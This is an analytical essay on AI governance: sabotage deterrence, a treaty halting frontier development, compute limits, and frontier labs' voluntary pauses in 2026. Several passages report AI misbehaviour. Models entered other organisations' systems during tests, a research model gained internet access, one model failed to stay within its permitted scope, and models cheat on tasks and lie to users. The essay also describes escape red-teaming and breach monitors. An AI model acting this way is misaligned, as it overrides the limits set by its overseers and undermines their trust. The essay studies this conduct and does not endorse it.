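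Finally, each side has to believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney think that American leaders might dismiss a Chinese warning as a bluff, and that Chinese leaders might decide a nuclear war was worse than the risk of American domination. Governments now treat AI training as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change as officials grasp the danger, and they note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already exist to prepare such operations. This is good evidence that states will acquire the means of sabotage, but weaker evidence that a president would use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be some who haven't heard of it.

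Threats of sabotage are harder to believe when the sabotage is secret. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a state could not tell who had attacked it, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project whoever is responsible. But a company that mistook sabotage for a technical fault would fix the fault and carry on.

### Whether losing the project is punishment enough

Even a believable threat of sabotage may fail to deter a state. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the original proposal, argues that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by letting a rival destroy it. The state may therefore decide to continue and risk sabotage.

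A small calculation shows how much more the threat would need. Let success be worth G and let q be the chance that sabotage stops the project. If it does, the racing state loses C more than it would have lost by halting. Racing is a bad bet only if qC > (1 − q)G, or

C > G(1 − q) / q.

If sabotage works nine times in ten, the threat deters a race only if the extra loss from being sabotaged exceeds a ninth of the value of success. If it works half the time, the extra loss must exceed the whole value. The money wasted on a ruined project is unlikely to be enough when the prize is world dominance. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to threaten wider punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that this would be much more dangerous than threatening the project alone.

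Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would help even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend resources protecting its data centres, and it might choose slower methods less likely to provoke an attack. If it refused all inspection, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a race. If attacks became routine, the result would resemble both sides carrying out Plan B.

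### Two states misread each other

Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of danger and often misreads them. Suppose neither the United States nor China is within a year of automating AI research, and each has threatened to sabotage the other if it starts. American satellites find a large new data centre in China. It was built to serve customers, but American analysts take it as a sign that China is close to automating AI research. The US government moves its own research computers to scattered, fortified sites, and China takes this as preparation for a race.

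Suppose Chinese leaders believe there is a probability p that the Americans have started the project. They count American domination as a loss of 100. They expect an attack to bring a loss of 30, including the risk of war, and to have a 60 percent chance of stopping the project. They therefore expect to lose 100p if they wait and 30 + 40p if they attack, so they will attack if p is above 50 percent.

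Chinese spies detect automated research nine times in ten when it is happening, but they also report it three times in ten when it isn't. Before the Americans moved their computers, China thought there was a 20 percent chance that they had started automated research. A false report then raised this estimate to 43 percent, and China did nothing. American officials heard about the report and concluded that China's threat was a bluff. After the move, China's estimate starts at 30 percent, so the next false report raises it to 56 percent, and China attacks a project that doesn't exist. The last row of the table shows how the results could change if inspections cut false reports to one in 20.

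| False reports when no automated research is happening | Suspicion before a report | Suspicion after a report | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 43% | Waits, even if the Americans have started |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | Attacks, even if they have not |
| 5% | 20% | 82% | Attacks, usually with good reason |

The threat of sabotage deters a race only if holding back protects a country from attack and racing does not. If China waits no matter what evidence it has, the threat doesn't prevent a race. If it attacks on poor evidence, the Americans gain little safety by holding back, so they might as well race. Inspections help, but with a 5 percent chance of a false report each year, the chance of at least one in a decade is still 40 percent. China would do better to demand a second inspection than to attack after one report. If the second inspection were independent and equally accurate,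 the chance of two false reports in the same year would be one in 400, or about 2.5 percent over a decade. But requiring both reports would mean missing about a fifth of real violations.

An attack might then grow into a war that neither side expected to lose. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI power is harder to measure than a stock of missiles or aircraft. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. For example, American leaders could be relying on research computers that Chinese hackers had compromised months earlier.

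### Joining the threat to an agreement

Some RAND researchers would drop the threat of sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each protects itself by dispersing and hardening its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Resilience reduces what an attacker can gain, so it suits a race in which AI improves gradually and no single moment is decisive. If one country could suddenly pull far ahead, the same measures would protect its project from everyone who wanted to stop it and make its chips harder for inspectors to find.

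Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by showing that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. For example, it could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. They admit that such promises are hard to believe, since breaking them could bring enormous gains and a later government might want something different. But an adversary that already has doubts about American dominance may need only a little more reassurance to hold back.

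Multi-sovereign deterrence, a 2026 proposal, keeps the threat of sabotage and adds an international organisation. The organisation would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Both the organisation and every member state could monitor the work and halt it. The organisation could cut off access to compute, and states could use collective off switches or, in extreme cases, intervene alone. Sharing these powers is meant to stop the organisation from becoming a tyranny. France, Britain and the European Union could begin by forming a coalition and announcing, in somewhat ambiguous terms, what would make them intervene.

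Concentrating compute would make dangerous projects much easier to see and disable. But the United States and China would have to hand over most of their best machines, and a coalition that threatened them before they agreed would be relying on the kind of threat that critics of MAIM find hard to believe. Giving more countries the power to intervene would also create more chances for error. If ten states each had an independent 1 percent chance a year of acting on a false report, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be nearly 10 percent. That risk might be tolerable if a mistake led to a temporary shutdown, but not if it led to a missile strike.

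*AI 2040* proposes a narrower threat, which applies chiefly to the United States and China and only to data centres built after they sign a deal. The two countries would keep running their own AI programmes, whereas multi-sovereign deterrence would put most frontier compute under common control. MAIM and multi-sovereign deterrence are meant to stop a dangerous project, while under *AI 2040* the new data centres would be destroyed if the agreement collapsed. Both countries would still have their older machines and everything they had learned in the meantime.

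## Stopping frontier development indefinitely

If every country stopped frontier development, no laboratory would have a lead to protect, and no state would need to threaten another's data centres. But the United States and China would still have to agree on the halt and enforce it on everyone else. If they had failed to negotiate a slowdown, they might fail to negotiate a halt too. Supporters of a halt think it is a better agreement to seek than a slowdown.

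### The case for stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long been the main advocate of a halt. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Later that year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) set out a draft agreement. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

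MIRI's argument starts from the fact that developers can shape a model's goals only indirectly, through training. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not even solved problems much easier than alignment. Users can still trick the best models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and the models sometimes cheat on their tasks and lie to users. People might not survive the first serious mistake with a superintelligence.

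Scher and colleagues admit that a ban is usually a poor way to deal with a dangerous technology. They make an exception for AI because they think humanity could probably survive the other disasters it might cause, but not a loss of control. They consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

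If advocates of a halt are right about the danger, drastic action is justified, but another action might reduce the danger more. If a halt collapsed after ten years, the race that followed could be faster than the one it stopped. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 40 percent. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him as favouring many partial measures, technical and political, over relying on a single ban.

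MIRI's supporters can also argue that a halt is easier to enforce than a managed slowdown. The two governments would not have to keep negotiating over how capable the next systems may be, and inspectors would need to know only whether a data centre was training a new model, not whether the model was safe. This advantage is limited to data centres, though, because a halt also makes governments decide which research to forbid, while the negotiated slowdown lets research continue and has companies publish it.

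### An off switch, a halt and a permanent ban

MIRI distinguishes the ability to halt AI development, which it calls an off switch, from the decision to halt. MIRI's *Summary* of its four trajectories argues that governments should start building the off switch now because building it could take years. A government that doesn't think a halt is necessary could still want an off switch if it worries mainly about terrorism or a destabilising arms race.

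A serious AI accident might then persuade governments to use the off switch for a short pause, during which they could prepare a lasting moratorium. MIRI cautions that a catastrophe might come without such a warning. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advises against building an off switch and waiting. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. This advice makes sense if the danger could arrive without warning. A government that doubts this would learn more by building the switch first, but companies would continue frontier development in the meantime.

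MIRI's proposed halt would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. Some activists instead want a permanent ban and the destruction of existing general-purpose models, because no experiment could prove that a superintelligence would stay safe forever.

Under a conditional halt, someone must decide when the condition has been met. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China the first seats on an executive council with power over the agreement, including its limits on training. If each had a veto over resuming development, either could make a conditional halt permanent.

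### What a halt would forbid

MIRI's draft limits how much computation developers can use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. The table combines the limits in the conference paper with the separate limit on further training from MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement. The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

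| Activity | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden | More than 6 months |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden | More than 5 years |

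A group that stayed within the 16-chip limit would need about five years to break the strictest training limit, so the limit on chips backs up the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a single H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so the rules would affect very few households. The limit on further training is presumably lower because a developer could otherwise improve a powerful existing model with little computing power.

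These limits are well below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the strict limit allows. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model with that much computation. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

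To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find the chips. Its members would trace sales, require owners to report their holdings, watch electricity use, inspect suspicious sites and encourage whistleblowers. Much of the stock is easy to locate because five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Inspectors would initially work inside the data centres. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could reduce the need for inspections by showing whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Under *Article II* of the draft treaty on the book's website, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

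AI 2040's Plan S is similar. *AI 2040 Plan S Shut It All Down*, an AI-generated podcast and therefore only a second-hand source, describes a halt by 2030 in which existing models keep running and American and Chinese auditors work inside each other's projects. Major countries ban AI research, and computer scientists come to view it the way biologists view human cloning. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes its estimate that progress would slow at least tenfold.

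MIRI also wants to restrict research, since better algorithms could make models more capable without more training. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would help people evade inspection. In its summary of the trajectories, MIRI also proposes restricting publication of discoveries that would let people build superintelligence with much less compute, and steering leading researchers into safer work. Narrow systems for biology and medicine would probably stay legal.

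Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody else did, another country might catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose that the United States and China form a coalition that offers other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposes sanctions on any that refuse. Abecassis compares the coalition to a defensive military alliance between former enemies who face a common threat. If sanctions failed, its members might have to sabotage a foreign project, which would carry its own dangers. The line they enforced would at least be clearer than "fully automated research", since a large cluster of unmonitored chips would itself be a violation.

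### Hidden chips and covert projects

Epoch AI estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. At that scale, the 1 to 1.5 percent of AI compute that inspectors might miss would equal 200,000 to 300,000 H100s. With 300,000, a covert project could pass MIRI's strict limit in under three hours, and in about ten days it could train a model with a hundred times the computation the limit allows.

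A single large model would not give a covert project superintelligence, because its researchers would also need compute for many experiments. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage.

A rough calculation shows how much this estimate depends on the size of the project used for comparison. Tom Davidson reports in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the team thinks ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If this also holds for smaller amounts, a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need about 19 years to complete a takeoff that would take one year with all of it. But no company has all of it, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that organizations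 other than the top laboratories use much of it. If the leading company had 15 percent and could complete takeoff in a year, the covert project, with a tenth as much compute, would need only about five years. More than a decade is a plausible estimate, but treating it as a minimum would be risky.

The project would also have to stay hidden. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes *AI 2040* as giving a Chinese covert project less than a 10 percent chance of staying undetected and moving fast enough to win. The reader argues that China might cheat anyway, since the deal would slow the United States even if the covert project failed. That estimate is for the negotiated slowdown, in which the legal frontier keeps advancing. Under a halt the frontier stays still, so even a slow covert project would eventually pass it.

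Cheating would also become harder to sustain as chips failed, because replacements would have to come from factories with inspectors on site. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year, only about a third would be left after ten years. The longer the cheating went on, the more chances employees would have to reveal it.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train when a halt began. After ten more years at that rate, it would take about 3 × 10²². Sixteen unmonitored H100s could do that in eight weeks, so limits on chips would no longer prevent someone from training it. If Plan S slowed this progress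 tenfold, the same system would still take about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations after ten years, far more than a small group could manage.

This is the best argument for restricting research as well as chips, although it probably overstates the need. Ho and colleagues measured progress while researchers were getting more compute every year. Under a halt, researchers could not run large experiments or check whether a new idea worked at scale. In a discussion among the AI Futures Project's readers, one commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. If so, limits on chips alone would slow most of it. Sudden breakthroughs that work with little compute have also been rare, according to another reply, posted under a copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

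However, one such breakthrough might be enough to defeat the agreement, and nobody could undo the breakthrough once it was public. Scher and colleagues think their proposal would work if governments adopted it today, but concede that later advances could weaken it. The coalition could respond by lowering the limits, which would subject more people's computers to inspection.

### How long agreements last

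Alexander's precedents are the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. START I was in force from 1994 to 2009. New START was in force from 2011 to 2026, but its inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. The Iran deal took effect in January 2016, and President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

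A dispute over another issue undermined New START, and a change of US president ended the Iran deal. Better verification would not have saved either. A halt to frontier AI development would have to survive such disputes and changes of leadership for longer. If it had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. If the annual risk were 2 percent, those chances would be 82 and 55 percent.

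Some bans have done better, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which MIRI modelled its treaty's statement of purpose. Most countries have gone without nuclear weapons under it since 1970, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The treaty is popular partly because it lets members use nuclear power, just as MIRI would let them use existing AI. Yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it might not survive even one country building it.

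### What happens when a halt ends

If a halt stopped training but let factories keep making chips, a compute overhang would build up quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If that growth continued through a three-year halt, developers would end it with 27 times as much compute as they had at the start. Based on the relation Davidson reports, takeoff would then be about ten times as fast, taking about five weeks instead of a year.

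| Compute when development resumes | Speed of takeoff | Length of a takeoff that would have lasted a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | 1 year |
| 3 times (one year of growth at the 2025 rate) | 2.2 times | 5 to 6 months |
| 27 times (three years of growth at the 2025 rate) | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 100 times (*AI 2040*'s slowdown by 2033) | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 10,000 times (*AI 2040*'s slowdown by 2040) | About 600 times | Less than a day |

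Davidson criticizes the negotiated slowdown, in which compute keeps growing while governments hold back software. He compares the accumulated machines to dry tinder stacked in a city that is trying to keep out a fire. Unused algorithms would accumulate too, because companies would publish ones that the agreement forbade them to use, and a government that broke the deal could use them all at once. By the late 2030s, many companies and countries would have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. Each would then have a reason to break the agreement first, for fear that another might.

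How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If a race would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the slowdown could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

*AI 2040* relies on mutual destruction of data centres to deal with this problem. Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. If the United States cheated, China would have to start a process that would destroy its own data centres as well as American ones, and perhaps factories and robots too. The economic loss would be certain and immediate, while the Americans might already have copied their best models elsewhere.

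He leans towards pausing chip production and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would find it much harder to give up data centres that had become valuable. He admits that larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people can't read, and that software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does.

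Some readers doubt his numbers. One replied to a copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that nobody could compress a year of progress into a day without getting round every practical bottleneck at once. This objection is strongest for the last row of the table and weaker for an explosion lasting several weeks. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that what people know about alignment when an explosion starts may matter more than its speed. A pause could therefore reduce the danger even if it made the explosion faster, provided safety researchers used the time well.

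A halt would leave little compute overhang if it froze the number of chips. Tracking new chips, as MIRI proposes, would not be enough alone, because companies would want more chips to run existing models for more customers, and those chips could train new models as soon as the agreement failed. A halt meant to end safely would also need to limit chip production.

### Why AI 2040 recommends a slowdown

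In its discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project team wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, explains that the team members don't recommend it because they think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. If an agreement is likely to break down within a decade or two, they would rather use that time to make AI safe, with help from increasingly capable systems under guard.

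Economic growth is another reason to prefer a slowdown to a halt. In the slowdown scenario in *Plan A by AI 2040*, each American receives a $45,000 dividend in 2032 from the wealth AI creates. A halt would produce much less new wealth to share, so voters and companies would have less reason to put up with it. This argument depends on the scenario's very high growth forecasts. If growth were slower, the slowdown would lose part of its political advantage.

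Soares accepts much of the scenario but doubts that people working with AI systems would reach the right answers about alignment. He thinks an attempt at Plan A could still produce evidence that persuaded leaders to switch to Plan S. Switching would require them to give up a growing industry they had come to rely on.

Other supporters of a halt try to make it last longer or to give the extra time a purpose. The most drastic proposal is to dismantle the chip supply chain. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only a few factories use them. If governments destroyed those machines and many existing chips, developers would have to rebuild the industry before they could race again after an agreement failed. New factories would also be easier to detect than new algorithms. But the world would lose the fastest chips for other uses, and a covert project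 would become relatively stronger. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips is small compared with the roughly 20 million that exist now, but it might be the largest in the world once most of the others were destroyed.

A less drastic approach would restrict the supply of compute but allow work on algorithms to continue, which would avoid most controls on speech and research. A member of the Lightcone team that helped to produce *AI 2040* thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That estimate cannot be right if algorithms keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, because small clusters would become dangerous well before 15 years had passed. It is much more plausible if most algorithmic progress requires large experiments.

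A third suggestion, from one reader, is to use the extra decades to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable people could solve alignment or find a way to do without superintelligence. The AI Futures Project replied that enhancing most of the population would take at least 30 years and probably more than 60, and that some of the enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. Enhancing a small group of researchers could take less time, but a plan that depends on children not yet born would still need the halt to last for decades. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapse each year would probably fail before then.

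### Surveillance and forbidden research

The main civil-liberties objection is that a halt would replace the danger from AI with a danger from governments. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog feared real-time monitoring of all computing by the US and Chinese governments at least as much as superintelligence. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that slowing progress tenfold would require intrusive AI-assisted surveillance, because the line between legitimate and forbidden research is much less clear than it is for cloning. It adds that AI good enough to police the ban might arrive only shortly before AI too dangerous to stop.

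MIRI's draft does not require universal monitoring at the start. Its inspectors would concentrate on data centres, chip factories and clusters worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, which few people own. Governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons without watching every physicist and chemist. MIRI also thinks that building the off switch through international cooperation would carry less risk of dictatorship than a race that left one government in control.

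The answer is less convincing for a halt that lasts decades. If algorithms improved, inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers. Rules on research would run into this problem sooner, because a new training method can begin as an idea on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues want the rules to be narrow, but narrow rules would miss discoveries in neighbouring fields that turned out to make superintelligence easier to build.

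Secrecy could also weaken the agreement. In the readers' discussion, one supporter of strict controls proposed limiting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant pointed out that if those laboratories found a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know it, and either could use it secretly. The supporter agreed that this would be very dangerous but still preferred it to publication, because fewer people could act on the discovery. A government that wanted both secrecy and public trust could publish the reasons for its rules and let courts review them, but the courts would need to see some of the secret research to judge whether it was dangerous.

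### Who supports a halt

Polls suggest that many Americans like the idea. In a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, 63 percent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In an October 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, another group critical of the race, 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable or should never be built. Only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development. Both questions were about superintelligence in general and did not ask whether people would accept inspections, research bans or losses in their pension funds, so support for an actual treaty could be much lower.

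In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. This is close to MIRI's conditional halt, though signatories did not have to endorse limits on chips or research. Employees of frontier companies were more cautious in their 2026 letter, which Larsen quotes as requesting "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request is closer to an off switch than to a halt.

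Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed a halt, and the White House still describes AI as a race to win. Both governments may be more receptive to a request for tools, because officials who want to win the race and those who want to stop it can both see a use for knowing where the other country's chips are.

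## Whether laboratories hold back when nothing compels them

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has ordered its AI companies to slow down, so for now any slowdown depends on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised years ago to hold back under certain conditions, and both had dropped those promises by the end of April 2026. But each also stopped some of its work that year, though no law required it.

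### Two promises and their withdrawal

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI addressed the danger of a late race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI still listed this clause among its safeguards in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023, but its April 2026 principles no longer contain it, as Euronews (2026) reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology so broadly that nobody held the ring. This is a reason to prefer several competitors to a single winner, but it doesn't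 explain why OpenAI should go on competing with a careful project that was about to succeed.

OpenAI never acted on the clause. It could easily have avoided doing so, because it would have judged for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, which gave it a standing reason to keep racing. By 2026, forecasts such as Kokotajlo's made the conditions that would trigger the clause seem much closer.

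Anthropic's promise was more specific. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of AI capability and the safety measures each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the measures in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some outside review of those reports.

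Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member preferred a flexible response to binding the company in advance.

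This reasoning is a sound objection to a pause that lasts longer than the company's lead, and the old pledge could have required such a pause. Anthropic would have had to stay paused until its safeguards were adequate, even if that took years and several rivals overtook it. A company willing to pause only while it stayed ahead could not have kept that pledge, so dropping it doesn't prove that Anthropic would race whatever the risk. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and it withdrew the pledge because they hadn't followed its example, which it had known was possible from the start.

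In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that withdrawing a promise does harm even if the promise was a mistake. One harm is that outsiders have less reason to believe the next promise. Anthropic lists two more versions of the policy in April 2026 and another in May. The changes may have been improvements, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on a document that Anthropic may rewrite within weeks.

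### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI's first pauses of the year followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. They affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Anthropic later delayed pretraining, the longer, earlier stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data.

| Company and time | What it stopped | What prompted it | How long | What continued |
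|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in; signs that its coming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability; riskier reinforcement learning | Its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests | Several weeks | Product releases |
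| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October | Security testing; the pause did not cover less capable models |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests | Replaced by Astra 6.2 by late November | Work on later models |
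| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic; it wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January | Product releases, including two on 9 November |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | It wanted to get better at detecting misuse | No fixed end | Sales of existing models |

The account of the first pause comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* gives the start date of the largest run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that work on customer products continued. Anthropic described its August halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, so that entry rests on press reports.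 The release of that model's successor is recorded in thezvi's *AI #196*.

OpenAI says the August work caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Some of the cost will last, because a new monitoring system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If the system detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts safety, security and research staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule may matter more than the two-week pause, because staff know in advance when to stop and don't have to consider what competitors are doing. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

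The new controls did not prevent the September incident. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, announced in late October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then OpenAI had been training again for three weeks, having decided alone that its systems were safe enough.

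Anthropic says no actual or suspected incident prompted its November delay, which sets it apart from the other training pauses. The company moved staff to security work and fixed over 18,000 issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

### Whether pausing cost anyone the lead

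OpenAI kept its place after the first pause. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, but OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked Astra and Fable 5.1 joint first on its index with 53 points each.

The September pause coincided with a loss in the rankings. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it led the same index with 58 points. The pause can't have caused this, since Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before it began. Products appear months after the decisions behind them, so rankings during a pause are little guide to how far it will eventually set a laboratory back.

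The same delay makes it too early to judge Anthropic's November decision. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile repost of news about the decision, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI also released Astra 6.2. Any harm to Anthropic from the delay should appear in 2027, when the model would otherwise have been ready.

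OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", but NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports no figure from the company. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, excluding the wait for the largest run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is close to the five weeks Lifland's estimates allow under Plan C, but Anthropic postponed only one stage of one model. Its researchers could still improve the training method during the delay, which would recover part of the lost time.

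Anthropic's largest claimed sacrifice was holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei estimated that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But a developer can still use a model it withholds from customers to build the next one, so the delay may slow the company's sales without slowing its research.

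### Calls for everyone to slow down

Employees of the frontier companies had already asked for outside help in their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which did not ask any employer to stop alone. Amodei adopted the phrase "pacing the frontier" in September.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could not learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he argues, an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

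Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first, which lets outsiders check whether a company has slowed down but doesn't make it slow down. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He also insists that China must not overtake the United States, and supports tighter controls on chips and on copying models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

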